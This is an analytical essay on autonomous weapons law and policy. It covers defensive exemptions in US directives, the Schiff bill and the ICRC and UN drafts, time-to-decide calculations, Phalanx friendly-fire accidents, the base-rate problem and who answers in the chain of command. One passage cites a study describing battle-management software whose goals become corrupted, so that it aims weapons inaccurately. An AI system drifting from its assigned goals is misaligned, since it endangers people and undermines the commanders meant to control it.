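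The usual argument for the exception, however, is speed. It is strongest for active protection systems, which defend a tank by firing at incoming rockets and missiles. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. No one could examine a target and approve a shot in that time, and all 17 models in SIPRI's survey carry out the whole engagement automatically.

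### How much time is left for a human?

For other threats, a simple calculation shows whether an operator has time to approve a shot:

*Time left for a human = (detection range ÷ closing speed) − tracking time − interceptor flight time*

Closing speed is how fast the threat approaches. Tracking time is how long the system needs to establish the threat's path and prepare to fire. The examples below use assumed figures, except for the tracking time for the missile. That figure is based on the Rapier, a British air-defence system, which SIPRI says takes six seconds from detection to launch.

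| | Fast anti-ship missile | Slow attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 8 km | 5 km |
| Closing speed | 700 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Time until it arrives | 11.4 s | 100 s |
| Tracking time | 6 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor flight time | 2 s (shells) | 30 s (interceptor drone) |
| Time left for a human | 3.4 s | 60 s |

Even these figures overstate the operator's time, because they are based on intercepting the threat just as it arrives. If the ship must stop the missile a kilometre away, the operator loses another 1.4 seconds and has only two left, which is enough to press a button but not to check anything. Stopping the drone 500 metres away reduces the operator's time by ten seconds, but the remaining 50 are enough to look at a camera image and ask whether any friendly aircraft are nearby.

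Individual approval is clearly impossible against the missile but not against the drone, so a rule that exempts "missile and drone defence" as a single category removes human approval in many cases where there is time for it. A minute does not guarantee a good decision, as the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 showed, but it gives a well-informed operator a chance to notice a mistake.

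Whether a defensive weapon may fire without approval for each shot depends more on the situation than on the type of weapon. If another ship or an aircraft detected the same missile at 25 kilometres, the operator would have almost 28 seconds by the formula. A small quadcopter that appears from behind a building 300 metres away, flying at 30 metres per second, arrives in ten seconds and may leave the operator no time to decide.

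If twenty slow drones arrive together, an operator with 50 seconds has 2.5 seconds to decide on each. This is a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle individually. But if the drones are flying in formation from enemy territory, the operator can approve an attack on the whole formation, which is called group approval. This is much harder if they arrive from several directions among other air traffic.

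An army could build the calculation into the weapon. The software would estimate the time left for each approaching object, and the weapon could fire without approval only when that time fell below a fixed threshold, such as 15 seconds. This would confine automatic fire to cases where lack of time is the reason for it. But an operator might let the time run out whenever he was unsure, so the army would have to check how often that happened.

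### What the American exemptions waive

The Pentagon's directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, but using them in an attack still requires human judgement and legal justification.

The exemption leaves the 2023 directive's other requirements in place. The U.S. Department of Defense must still test an exempt weapon and review whether it is lawful, and the rules on human judgment and the law of war still apply. Officials must also record why they consider the weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify it in a way that falls outside the exemption. A base commander who reprogrammed an exempt anti-missile gun to shoot intruders without that approval would break the directive, even if the base were under attack.

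Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to a ship's defensive gun as they do to a bomber.

The review is still a significant safeguard to lose, because it brings in officials from outside the weapon's own programme. But it seems to have been used little. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either the department had no autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, or it was interpreting those exemptions broadly.

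### The objective: stopping an attack under way

The first limit on defensive autonomy is that the weapon should be used only to intercept an attack that has already begun. It should not strike an enemy who may attack later, or keep people out of an area by firing at whatever enters it.

The 2012 directive expressed this fairly well by exempting human-supervised weapons used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed installations and platforms, such as a base or a ship. "Intercept" matters most, because it excludes destroying a launcher that has not fired. "Local" links the weapon to the installation or platform it protects.

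In practice, a weapon can apply this limit only through measurements. SIPRI describes three tests that Phalanx uses. The object must be getting closer, its predicted path must lead to the defended point, and its speed must lie within a set range. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, estimates where each one will land to decide whether to intercept it. These tests cannot establish what an enemy intends, but they limit fire to objects that move as an attacking weapon would, whereas a gun without them might fire at anything inside a boundary.

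The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive widened the exemption to include "networked defense", in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base or vehicle it protects. This makes military sense because a launcher several kilometres outside a base may stop a missile earlier. But it makes "local" vague, because the directive gives no maximum distance. The directive also gives no number of seconds for "time-critical", so an army could use the term for a drone attack even if the operator has a full minute to respond.

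The new directive added a separate exemption for supervised weapons that select and engage equipment "for defending" deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exemption omits the words "local", "intercept" and "time-critical". Read literally, it could cover a weapon that destroys an enemy radar because the radar might help someone attack a drone boat later. The drafters may have meant only interception, but they used the narrower words in the preceding paragraph.

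Senator Schiff's bill keeps both exemptions in almost the same words. The U.S. Senate text refers to "protecting" uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and again does not require an attack to be under way.

### The target class: equipment, and preferably military equipment

The second limit concerns what the weapon may select. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 directive replaced this phrase with "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Both versions require senior review for a gun that fires at people, but the older wording was clearer to an ordinary reader because it explicitly excluded humans.

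"Materiel" includes lorries, radios and passenger aircraft as well as missiles and drones. The law of war prohibits attacking a civilian lorry, but the exemption does not require the weapon's targets to be military by nature.

The ICRC would add that requirement. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a military objective only while the army uses it, but it looks the same afterwards. An autonomous weapon whose target profile matches the bus might therefore strike it on the way to school. Missiles don't pose this problem because they never return to civilian use.

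The restriction is harder to apply to cheap drones. An army can buy the same quadcopter as a wedding photographer and fit a grenade to it. Lawyers could argue that the grenade makes it a weapon and therefore military by nature. But if the army uses the quadcopter only to watch the enemy, it seems to be a military objective by use, like the bus. The ICRC's rule might then forbid using an automatic gun to shoot it down without an operator's approval. Requiring approval is reasonable where civilians fly similar drones, but inconvenient on a front line with no civilians.

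The ICRC cites the December 2025 draft from the UN's GGE on LAWS as an earlier source of its own restriction to objects that are military "by nature". But the draft's term is only "military objects", which could include a civilian bus while it is borrowed for military use.

| Text | What may the weapon defend? | What may it select by itself? | What limits apply near civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|
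| US directive of 2012 (exemption) | Crewed bases and platforms | Anything except humans | Only the general law and policy |
| US directive of 2023 (exemptions) | The same, with networked defence, and deployed uncrewed vehicles | Equipment | Only the general law and policy |
| Schiff bill (exemptions) | Almost the same as in 2023 | Equipment | Review returns in populated areas, but not for the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
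| UN draft of December 2025 | Not limited to defence | "Military objects" | A defined perimeter, with limits on duration, area and number of engagements |
| ICRC proposals of 2026 | Not limited to defence | Military objectives by nature | Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |

The criteria in the American texts thus depend mainly on the weapon's purpose, while the ICRC's depend on its targets and surroundings. An autonomous weapon that searched an empty desert for enemy tanks could meet the ICRC's criteria, even during an invasion, but it would need senior review in the United States. The two approaches are compatible, and a careful exception would use both.

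#### What went wrong with Phalanx

Limiting a weapon to a narrow class of targets reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them, partly because the weapon detects only a sensor pattern used to identify that class. For example, objects other than missiles can pass Phalanx's three tests.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, metallic material that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate *Jarrett* was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the *Missouri*. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

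Accounts of what led to this differ. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, from a US Defense Department investigation, places it during a real Iraqi missile attack and calls it a malfunction without identifying the cause. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after a British ship saw smoke from a fire ashore and wrongly warned of a missile. In either case, the gun fired at chaff, which drifts slowly, so the limits on speed and path should have excluded it if they were working and set correctly.

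The second accident happened during an exercise west of Hawaii on 4 June 1996. An American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri*, but the ship's Phalanx locked onto the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the jet was flying towards the ship's area at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind it, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At that speed, the target would have been more than twenty seconds behind the jet by the American figure, or about half a second by the Japanese one.

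The Japanese investigation blamed human error rather than the mechanical fault people had first suspected. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and it faulted the captain for not noticing (The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996)). The gun was therefore under human supervision when it fired, and its target profile was too broad to exclude the aircraft, because a jet can approach a ship much as a missile does.

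A minimum target speed of 200 metres per second would have excluded the A-6, but it would also exclude every slow attack drone. Lowering the minimum to 40 metres per second to include the drones would also admit helicopters and light aircraft. These drones therefore make it harder to keep the target class narrow by speed alone, and an army that uses automatic fire against them needs another test, such as a camera image. TWZ notes that later versions of Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras that help crews identify targets.

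The 1991 accident also shows that a defensive weapon can endanger others even when it chooses the right target, because shells that miss or pass through the target keep going. If the chaff had been an Iraqi missile, the same burst might still have hit the *Missouri* behind it.

### The environment: few civilians, a defined area and a short time

The third limit is on where and for how long the weapon may operate. The ICRC wants a treaty to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, and notes that some armies already put up barriers to do this.

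#### Why accurate recognition is not enough

The proportion of civilians in an area can matter more than the weapon's accuracy. Suppose an automatic gun has software that recognises 95% of fighters and misclassifies 2% of civilians as fighters. The gun watches an area with 20 fighters and 500 civilians and checks each person once.

The software recognises 19 of the 20 fighters (95%) and misidentifies 10 of the 500 civilians (2%) as fighters. The gun therefore fires at 29 people, about a third of them civilians, even though the software classifies 98% of civilians correctly.

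| Civilians in the area | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 500 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 5,000 | 19 | 100 | 84% |

This is called the base-rate problem. When civilians greatly outnumber fighters, even a small error rate produces many wrongful attacks. To reduce the civilian share of those attacked to 1% with 500 civilians present, the makers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.04%. Moving the gun to a place with fewer than ten civilians would have the same effect. The example could also undercount wrongful attacks, since some of the 19 fighters may be wounded or trying to surrender.

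The problem gets worse the longer the gun operates. If the gun checks everyone again each hour, and each check of a civilian has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 91 of the 500 civilians within ten hours. Real errors are not fully independent, because software that misreads a man's walking stick once will probably misread it again, so the true number might be lower. But the gun will have found nearly all the fighters in the first hour, so each extra hour would still add mostly civilians.

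A limit on the number of engagements reduces the number of mistakes but not their rate, which stays at a third. If the gun must stop after three attacks until an officer authorises more, it will attack about one civilian instead of ten, and someone will have a chance to notice any mistakes before it fires again.

The same calculation gives much better results for missile defence. In a sea area closed to other traffic, there may be nothing in the air except missiles, so even a mediocre recogniser has little else to mistake for one. False alarms also differ in how much harm they do, from wasting ammunition on a seagull to possibly killing hundreds of people on an airliner.

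#### Closing the airspace

Air defence crews need more than a boundary on the map, because aircraft cross it at different heights and times. SIPRI reports that crews generally update their systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and use them to define zones where it is safe to fire. Many larger systems also send the kind of electronic challenge that the British Tornado did not answer in 2003, though SIPRI adds that short-range guns like Phalanx seldom have this feature. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, since an airliner carries no military equipment to answer with.

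The commander should therefore allow automatic fire only in a defined block of airspace that civilian traffic has left, and only while the block stays closed to that traffic. When it reopens, each shot should again need approval, even if the threat has not passed.

#### The Schiff bill's rule for populated areas

The Schiff bill is the only one of the American texts that narrows the defensive exemption because civilians are nearby. A weapon loses its exemption if the zone in which it may fire includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure". Officials must then certify that it can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings.

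This is a sensible addition, but the U.S. Senate text defines neither phrase, so it is unclear whether a naval base beside a small town would qualify. Officials would test only whether the weapon can tell targets apart, but much of the danger in a city comes from debris and stray shells, even when the weapon has correctly recognised a missile.

The rule applies only to the exemption for bases and crewed platforms. A weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle in the same city would stay exempt from review. It would still have to meet the bill's design rules, which require a designated time, area and set of targets, but no senior official would have to check that it did.

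### Hard cases

#### Crewed aircraft

A fighter jet is equipment and a military objective by nature, so an automatic attack on one could satisfy the American wording and even the ICRC's. But the attack would also kill the pilot, which raises the same difficulty as attacking a tank with its crew inside.

The argument from speed is weaker for jets than for missiles. If a ship detects a jet 50 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second, the crew has 200 seconds before it arrives. If the jet launches a missile, the weapon can fire at the missile automatically while an officer decides whether to fire at the jet. US Navy practice has been close to this. According to SIPRI, the Aegis system uses its fully automatic mode only in self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

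The distinction is hard to maintain when a jet looks like a missile on the screen. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two friendly Super Hornets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. Hours earlier, the ships around it had defended themselves against attacks from Yemen. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming anti-ship missile, and that soon afterwards someone radioed for the shooting to stop.

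Where crewed aircraft may be present, the better rule is to require approval for each shot unless the object's speed, height and path together rule out a crewed aircraft. Some missiles will not meet that test until they are very close. A commander who cannot accept that risk can keep friendly aircraft out of the zone, which protects them better than identifying them at the last second.

#### Sentry guns at borders

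A robotic sentry gun detects and tracks people near a border or base, and some models may be able to fire by themselves. SIPRI found three models in 2017, two South Korean and one Israeli. Israel used its Sentry Tech along the border with Gaza. South Korea developed its guns for possible use in the Demilitarized Zone with North Korea, but never installed them there because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. South Korea's Super aEgis II has reportedly guarded air bases in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

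These guns fall outside the exception because they target people, even though they are defensive in the ordinary sense and the Demilitarized Zone contains very few civilians. Their targets are also slow enough for an operator to approve each shot. A person running at five metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, and one who walks takes more than five minutes. Anyone crossing the line may be a refugee or a deserter rather than an attacker, and the operator can use that time to look at the camera feed, give a warning and see whether the person turns back.

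If a whole battalion charges the fence, an operator may not be able to approve fire on each soldier, but he can approve fire on the group if he can see it. The remaining case for automatic fire is an attack that comes after the enemy has cut the guns' communications. An army that keeps the absolute limit must either accept that its guns can't fire in such an attack or put soldiers close enough to control them by cable.

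#### Drone defence over cities

A drone flying towards a block of flats is attacking and has nobody on board, so it meets the first two limits. But firing at it could harm people nearby. TWZ reports that the Phalanx gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, so a two-second burst sends up to 150 shells over the city. The drone may also fall on a street with its warhead intact after being hit.

People can also die because a defensive weapon did not fire. In a hypothetical attack on a city by ten drones, each drone that gets through kills two people on average. Operators who approve each shot stop seven drones, while an automatic system stops nine and so saves four more lives. Automatic fire is then worthwhile only if its additional debris, stray shells and mistaken targets kill fewer than four people. That may well be true at night during a curfew with the airspace closed, but it is less likely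 at noon beside a working airport.

The slow drone in the earlier calculation left about a minute to respond, so a city can often have both human approval and effective defence. It can place sensors far outside the built-up area to gain time, and intercept drones there, where debris does less harm. Operators can approve fire on groups of drones as they cross the outer line. Automatic fire is then a last resort against drones that get through, using ammunition that destroys itself before it lands.

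#### Counter-fire at a launch crew

Some active protection systems can calculate the shooter's position as well as stop the rocket. Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks, does this, according to SIPRI. An engineer could connect such a system to a machine gun so that the tank automatically shot back at whoever fired.

Return fire is a new attack on people, even if it looks like self-defence, because the interception has already ended the first attack. Its purpose is to prevent a second rocket. The launch position does not show who is there now. The crew may have run away, leaving a family in the same building. Automatic return fire would also let an enemy choose the victims by firing from beside a school and leaving.

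The exemption for crewed platforms doesn't let a weapon fire back at a launcher and its crew on its own, because it permits only interception. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is less clear. If the weapon formally targeted the launcher, an army might argue that it was destroying equipment to defend the vehicle, even though the crew was standing next to the launcher. Drafters could rule out that argument by limiting both exemptions to objects already in flight. A tank commander who sees the shooter through his sights could still fire back at once, because a human would be making the decision.

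#### An uncrewed vehicle in enemy territory

An army could use a defensive system on a mission that is not defensive. For example, it could fit a robotic vehicle with a system that shoots down rockets, then send the vehicle into an enemy town to look for artillery. The area of automatic fire would move with the vehicle, so the commander might be unable to clear civilians from it beforehand.

An uncrewed vehicle also has nobody inside to protect. An active protection system on a crewed tank may save several lives, which can justify some danger to people nearby. An uncrewed vehicle has military value, and losing it might expose soldiers elsewhere, but that is a much weaker reason to endanger a bystander. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, which can hurt people nearby. SIPRI lists the risk to civilians and friendly troops among the reasons why the United States, which pioneered the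 technology, had not adopted it by 2017. Israel reportedly used Trophy in Gaza in 2014 without causing civilian casualties, but the tanks it protected were crewed.

Supervision is also harder. Both the directive and the Schiff bill require an operator to supervise the weapon, which he cannot do if the enemy jams the link. Published details of Trophy suggest that, on an uncrewed vehicle, it shuts down if communications fail. This keeps a human in charge but leaves the vehicle defenceless, and an army that often loses the link will be tempted to change the setting.

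The 2012 directive avoided most of these problems by exempting only the defence of occupied places and platforms. A narrower version of the 2023 exemption could let an uncrewed vehicle's defences fire automatically at rockets and missiles in flight, but only while its communications link works and sensors show nobody within range of the fragments. These defences should also lose their exemption from review in populated areas, as the Schiff bill already provides for weapons that protect people.

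## Who in the chain of command must authorise, and who answers for the result?

An officer has to switch a defensive gun to automatic mode before it can fire on its own. A strict limit on attacking people also requires a human to decide on each target. Armed forces already have detailed rules on who may make such decisions, but they wrote those rules for weapons that attack a target a person has chosen.

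### How armies delegate the authority to attack

A government passes the authority to use force down through its commanders, subject to rules of engagement that set out when, where, against whom and with which weapons troops may use it. These rules are often stricter than the law. For example, a government may forbid strikes within ten kilometres of a neutral border even though some of them would be lawful. Soldiers under fire can normally shoot back without asking anyone, but a planned attack needs approval from an officer who holds target engagement authority for that kind of target. A senior commander can keep this authority or delegate it, perhaps letting a brigade commander approve attacks on artillery but not on enemy leaders.

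The crew that fires must obtain positive identification separately from authorisation to attack. A pilot who recognises an enemy general beyond doubt may not attack him if the rules reserve that decision for someone more senior. The senior officer's approval to attack the general does not allow the pilot to attack a different man who is in the general's car.

Who may authorise an attack also depends on how many civilians it may kill. Staff estimate this from the weapon's blast, the buildings nearby and the number of people usually there at that hour. A higher estimate requires approval from someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that they had asked for it more than fifty times and that Donald Rumsfeld had approved every request.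 The same newspaper reported in 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike.

These thresholds only determine who makes the judgement. An attack below the threshold can still be disproportionate. Rumsfeld's record suggests that sending a decision upwards does not always lead to more refusals.

### Authorising conditions instead of a target

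Under profile approval, nobody can positively identify the target before launch, because nobody has found it yet. The commander authorises only the conditions for an attack, and the software makes the final match.

The thresholds for civilian harm also stop working as intended. Suppose a captain may approve only attacks in which his staff expect no civilian deaths, and each flight by a searching drone has a 2% chance of killing one civilian. The estimate for a single flight rounds down to zero, so he may approve it. If he launches fifty, the expected number is one death, and nobody with the authority to accept that death has considered it. An army can avoid this by applying the threshold to the total expected deaths from all the attacks that an authorisation allows, and by counting repeated authorisations of the same kind together.

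Responsibility also spreads across more people. A programmer builds the recognition software, a tester measures its errors, and the supplier decides what to tell the army. A commander then sets the conditions and an operator launches the drone. The tester may know that the software mistakes crutches for rifles, but not that the army will use it near a field hospital. The commander knows about the hospital but may never have seen the test results.

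Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, add that complex systems can behave in ways nobody programmed. They give the example of battle-management software that aims weapons inaccurately because its goals have become corrupted. They argue that such behaviour makes it harder to assign responsibility. It does make the cause of an error harder to find, but an army can still decide beforehand who must read the test results and who must check for hospitals.

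States disagree about whether the law needs to change. According to ThePrint, the chair of the UN talks said in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in humanitarian law, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, even if he did not order them. The main treaty provisions are Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor must prove three things:

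1. The commander had effective control over the subordinates. The Yugoslavia tribunal defined this as the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes, so high rank is not enough by itself.
2. He knew about the crimes, or had reason to. Additional Protocol I requires that he had information which should have enabled him to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach or about to commit one. The Rome Statute also covers a commander who should have known.
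3. He failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps in his power to prevent the crimes or to have them punished.

The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one, so the doctrine does not cover an unlawful killing by a drone unless a person under the commander committed a crime. The commander may still answer for his own decision to order or permit the attack, but the prosecutor must prove that he had the state of mind the crime requires.

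### A drone kills a wounded man

Suppose a colonel lets her officers use drones that attack anyone who matches a target profile. A captain loads the profile for a person with a rifle, sets an area and a two-hour limit, and orders a sergeant to launch. Earlier that morning a shell knocked an enemy soldier unconscious, and he is lying beside his rifle. The drone matches him to the profile, dives and kills him.

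The law protected this man because he was out of the fight, but nobody in this chain of command knew he existed. Additional Protocol I makes the attack a grave breach, a crime that states must prosecute, only if the attacker acted "in the knowledge that he is *hors de combat*". The International Criminal Court's crime of wilful killing also requires the killer to be aware of the facts that protected the victim.

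| Who | Most likely basis for liability | Where proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant | Wilful killing, if he saw that the man was unconscious and could have stopped the drone | He was not watching, or could not tell from the image |
| Captain | His own part in an unlawful attack, or neglect of duty | He knew only of a general risk |
| Colonel | Command responsibility, or her own decision to permit the drones | No subordinate committed a crime, and she did not know about this attack |
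| Programmer | Assisting a crime | There may be no crime to assist, and the work may have ended years earlier |
| Tester | Falsifying results | The tests were honest but did not include wounded people |
| Supplier | A civil claim for a defective product | Courts may refuse to hear claims about combat |
| State | Breach of the law of war, with a duty to compensate | The victim's family may have no court in which to sue |

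But if the sergeant was watching, saw that the man was motionless, understood that he was unconscious, and let the dive continue although he could have stopped it, the sergeant may have committed a crime. The colonel could then be liable if she learned of it afterwards and did nothing, even though she could not have prevented it. This creates a bad incentive, because an army that gives its operators no video keeps the people most likely to have guilty knowledge from acquiring it. A commander who cut the video for that reason would probably breach the duty to take constant care, but that breach is not automatically a war crime.

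The captain's legal position depends on the test results. Suppose they showed a 3% chance that any given flight would kill someone already wounded. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for wilful killing, so a court that followed it might convict an officer who ignored a serious risk. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused intended the death or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and a 3% risk is far below that.

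The colonel knew less about this attack but more about the overall risk. If she permitted 150 flights with independent risks, she could be about 99% sure that at least one would kill a wounded man. Courts have not settled whether knowing that some wounded man will die is enough to convict her of killing this one.

If an autonomous drone kills someone by mistake, the personnel involved are more likely to face military discipline than a war crimes trial. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military's inquiry found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but concluded that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, but none faced criminal charges. The crew in Kunduz had aimed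 the weapon, so a death caused by a drone that nobody aimed at the victim would probably not be punished more heavily.

#### What suppliers answer for

Suppliers are even harder to hold to account in court. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The state can therefore compensate victims' families even when no court finds an individual or a company at fault.

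It is sensible for the supplier to answer for what it knew and disclosed about its product, and for the army to answer for how it used the weapon. A supplier that hid the drone's failure to recognise wounded people would have denied the captain information he needed. If the supplier reported the failure clearly and the captain launched anyway, he was responsible for that decision. But the supplier should not approve attacks, because it is outside the chain of command and, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, may be unable to see how the military uses its software.

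### The Schiff bill's "designated commander"

U.S. Senator Schiff's bill would make one officer, the designated commander, accountable. It defines this commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with operational or administrative command authority over the weapon. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would also have to issue rules that make the chain of command for these weapons mirror the one for other operations.

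This has an advantage, because the colonel in the example can withdraw the drones, demand better tests or forbid their use after an artillery barrage, whereas the sergeant can only launch them or refuse. If the army could blame the sergeant for everything, its senior officers would have less reason to fix the drone. But the definition excludes the president and the defence secretary because they are civilians, even though either might have ordered the campaign.

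Read literally, however, the definition means the general or admiral in charge of the whole theatre of war, who is well above the colonel. For the air campaign against Iran, that would probably have been Admiral Brad Cooper. The words "or administrative" make even this uncertain. Each service trains and equips its units through a separate administrative chain with its own senior officer, so two people might fit the definition.

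An admiral cannot exercise the "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" that the bill requires for each of 500 targets a day, so he would have to approve broad classes of attacks or let subordinates decide. If he approved classes, the requirement could push the military towards profile approval, which the rest of the bill is meant to constrain. If subordinates decided, the person named as accountable would not have judged the attack. The normal chain of command allows delegation, but the bill leaves unclear how this fits with the commander's personal duty.

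Naming an officer would not make him guilty either, because the bill refers to accountability under existing military and international law, which still requires proof of control and knowledge. The International Criminal Court's case against Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how hard it can be to prove these against a distant commander. In 2016 judges convicted the Congolese militia leader over crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country.

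Congress could fix most of this by requiring two officers to be named as responsible. A senior commander would answer for allowing the weapon and for the limits on its use, and the officer who ordered the attack would answer for that decision. In the example, these would be the colonel and the captain. The bill already requires the Pentagon to train operators and designated commanders in a weapon's limitations. This is realistic for a colonel with a few types of drone, but less so for an admiral with dozens.

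### The UN's "responsible chain of human command and control"

Under the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 UN draft, states must ensure individual accountability for the use of autonomous weapons, including by operating them within a "responsible chain of human command and control". The draft does not specify who is accountable, what rank an officer needs, which decisions each person must make, or whether the person who answers must have approved the attack. Almost any regular army could claim to have such a chain already. The colonel, the captain and the sergeant all belong to such a chain, and it did not prevent the wounded man's death.

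The vagueness is partly deliberate, since a treaty has to fit armies that organise themselves differently. The provision still excludes some arrangements, such as a contractor's employee choosing targets outside any military hierarchy.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the group in March, stressed that chains of command must always be human and argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. The second claim is right if accountability means answering for the choice of victim. But an officer can fairly answer for giving up control, just as a driver who falls asleep answers for the crash.

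In the final week of talks, states were still arguing about who should be accountable and for what. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session on 2 September, records that Ukraine wanted to replace individual accountability "for the means and methods" of warfare with accountability for their use. That wording makes it clearer that the captain is accountable for using a weapon, but it could leave out the programmer and the tester. Ukraine replied that the paragraph on legal reviews already covered development and acquisition. But those reviews are the state's duty and do not make any individual accountable for a bad test.

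Britain asked for training throughout the chain of command, especially for those who operate the weapons. It also warned that requiring weapons to be "traceable" would not usually mean that an attack could be traced to an accountable person. Engineers use the term for reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output. An army could therefore fully trace how a weapon produced its output without knowing which officer should have refused to launch it.

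### The Australian proposals

The most practical proposals come from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, which published five draft procedures in a 2026 article for units that receive target recommendations from AI. The article describes an officer on a night shift who has ninety seconds to decide on a strike. An ally supplied the software, which reports a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff the officer has never met built the case over sixteen hours. The officer has to ask the legal adviser whether the ally's standard or their own applies.

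The journal proposes that:

- the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledge each before authorising the strike;
- staff flag a recommendation if the data are of unknown origin or come from an ally, or if someone has recently updated the model;
- a second officer approve strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm;
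- the legal adviser ask five set questions;
- the unit review AI-supported strikes afterwards.

The most valuable part is the legal adviser's questions. They include whether staff can verify that the target is lawful without relying on the AI, and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever standard the ally built into its software. The second question matters because, according to the journal, Australian commanders in practice work to the standard built into their partner's tool. If so, an ally's software has changed the limits of an Australian officer's authority without an order from the Australian government.

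There may not be enough time to follow the procedures. In the journal's example, the legal adviser has thirty seconds, which leaves six seconds to ask and answer each question. The journal suggests a shorter checklist for urgent strikes, but that reduces the time for judgement when mistakes are most likely. If nobody can answer the question about independent verification, it would be safer not to strike unless troops are in immediate danger. A flag for doubtful data is also a weak safeguard by itself, because under the proposal it changes the paperwork and the later review but does not stop the strike.

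These procedures assume that software recommends a particular target and a human then decides. If the captain's legal adviser had asked the verification question before the drone took off, the answer would have been no, because nobody had found a target yet. Applied strictly, the Australian question would therefore rule out profile approval against people, although the journal does not propose such a ban.

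The journal bases accountability for these strikes on command responsibility. That doctrine is a good basis for a commander's duty to supervise and investigate, but it makes the commander criminally liable only if a subordinate commits a crime. Units therefore also need rules that make neglect punishable, such as a duty to read the test results.

### Minimum conditions for accountable authorisation

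Every attack must be traceable to a named person who authorised it. Naming a group such as "the brigade" or "the targeting cell" is not enough, because each member can say that another was supposed to check. If two officers must approve an attack, each should be responsible for a stated part of the decision.

The person who authorises an attack must hold the necessary authority for as long as the weapon can attack. If a captain launches a drone at 11.30 with a two-hour limit and a ceasefire begins at noon, his authority to attack ends at noon, but the drone could still be searching until 13.30. An authorisation should therefore expire when the rules of engagement change, and an officer who takes over a shift should have to renew it or recall the weapon.

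The authoriser must know enough to judge the attack. For target approval, this includes who the target is, what evidence supports that identification, who is nearby and how the software tends to fail. The army has to give this officer the supplier's warnings and the testers' results in a form he can use. The Australian journal suggests that Defence publish a rule on when an updated or replaced model needs a new legal review, which would help keep that knowledge current.

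The authorising officer must also be free to refuse. The journal ends with a reminder to officers, "You can say no." This is true only if they have time to refuse and refusing does not ruin their careers. The U.S. Senate text permits but does not require the Pentagon to test whether operators have enough time and can reject recommendations. A superior who overrules a refusal should become the named authoriser, and no officer should have to carry out a clearly unlawful attack.

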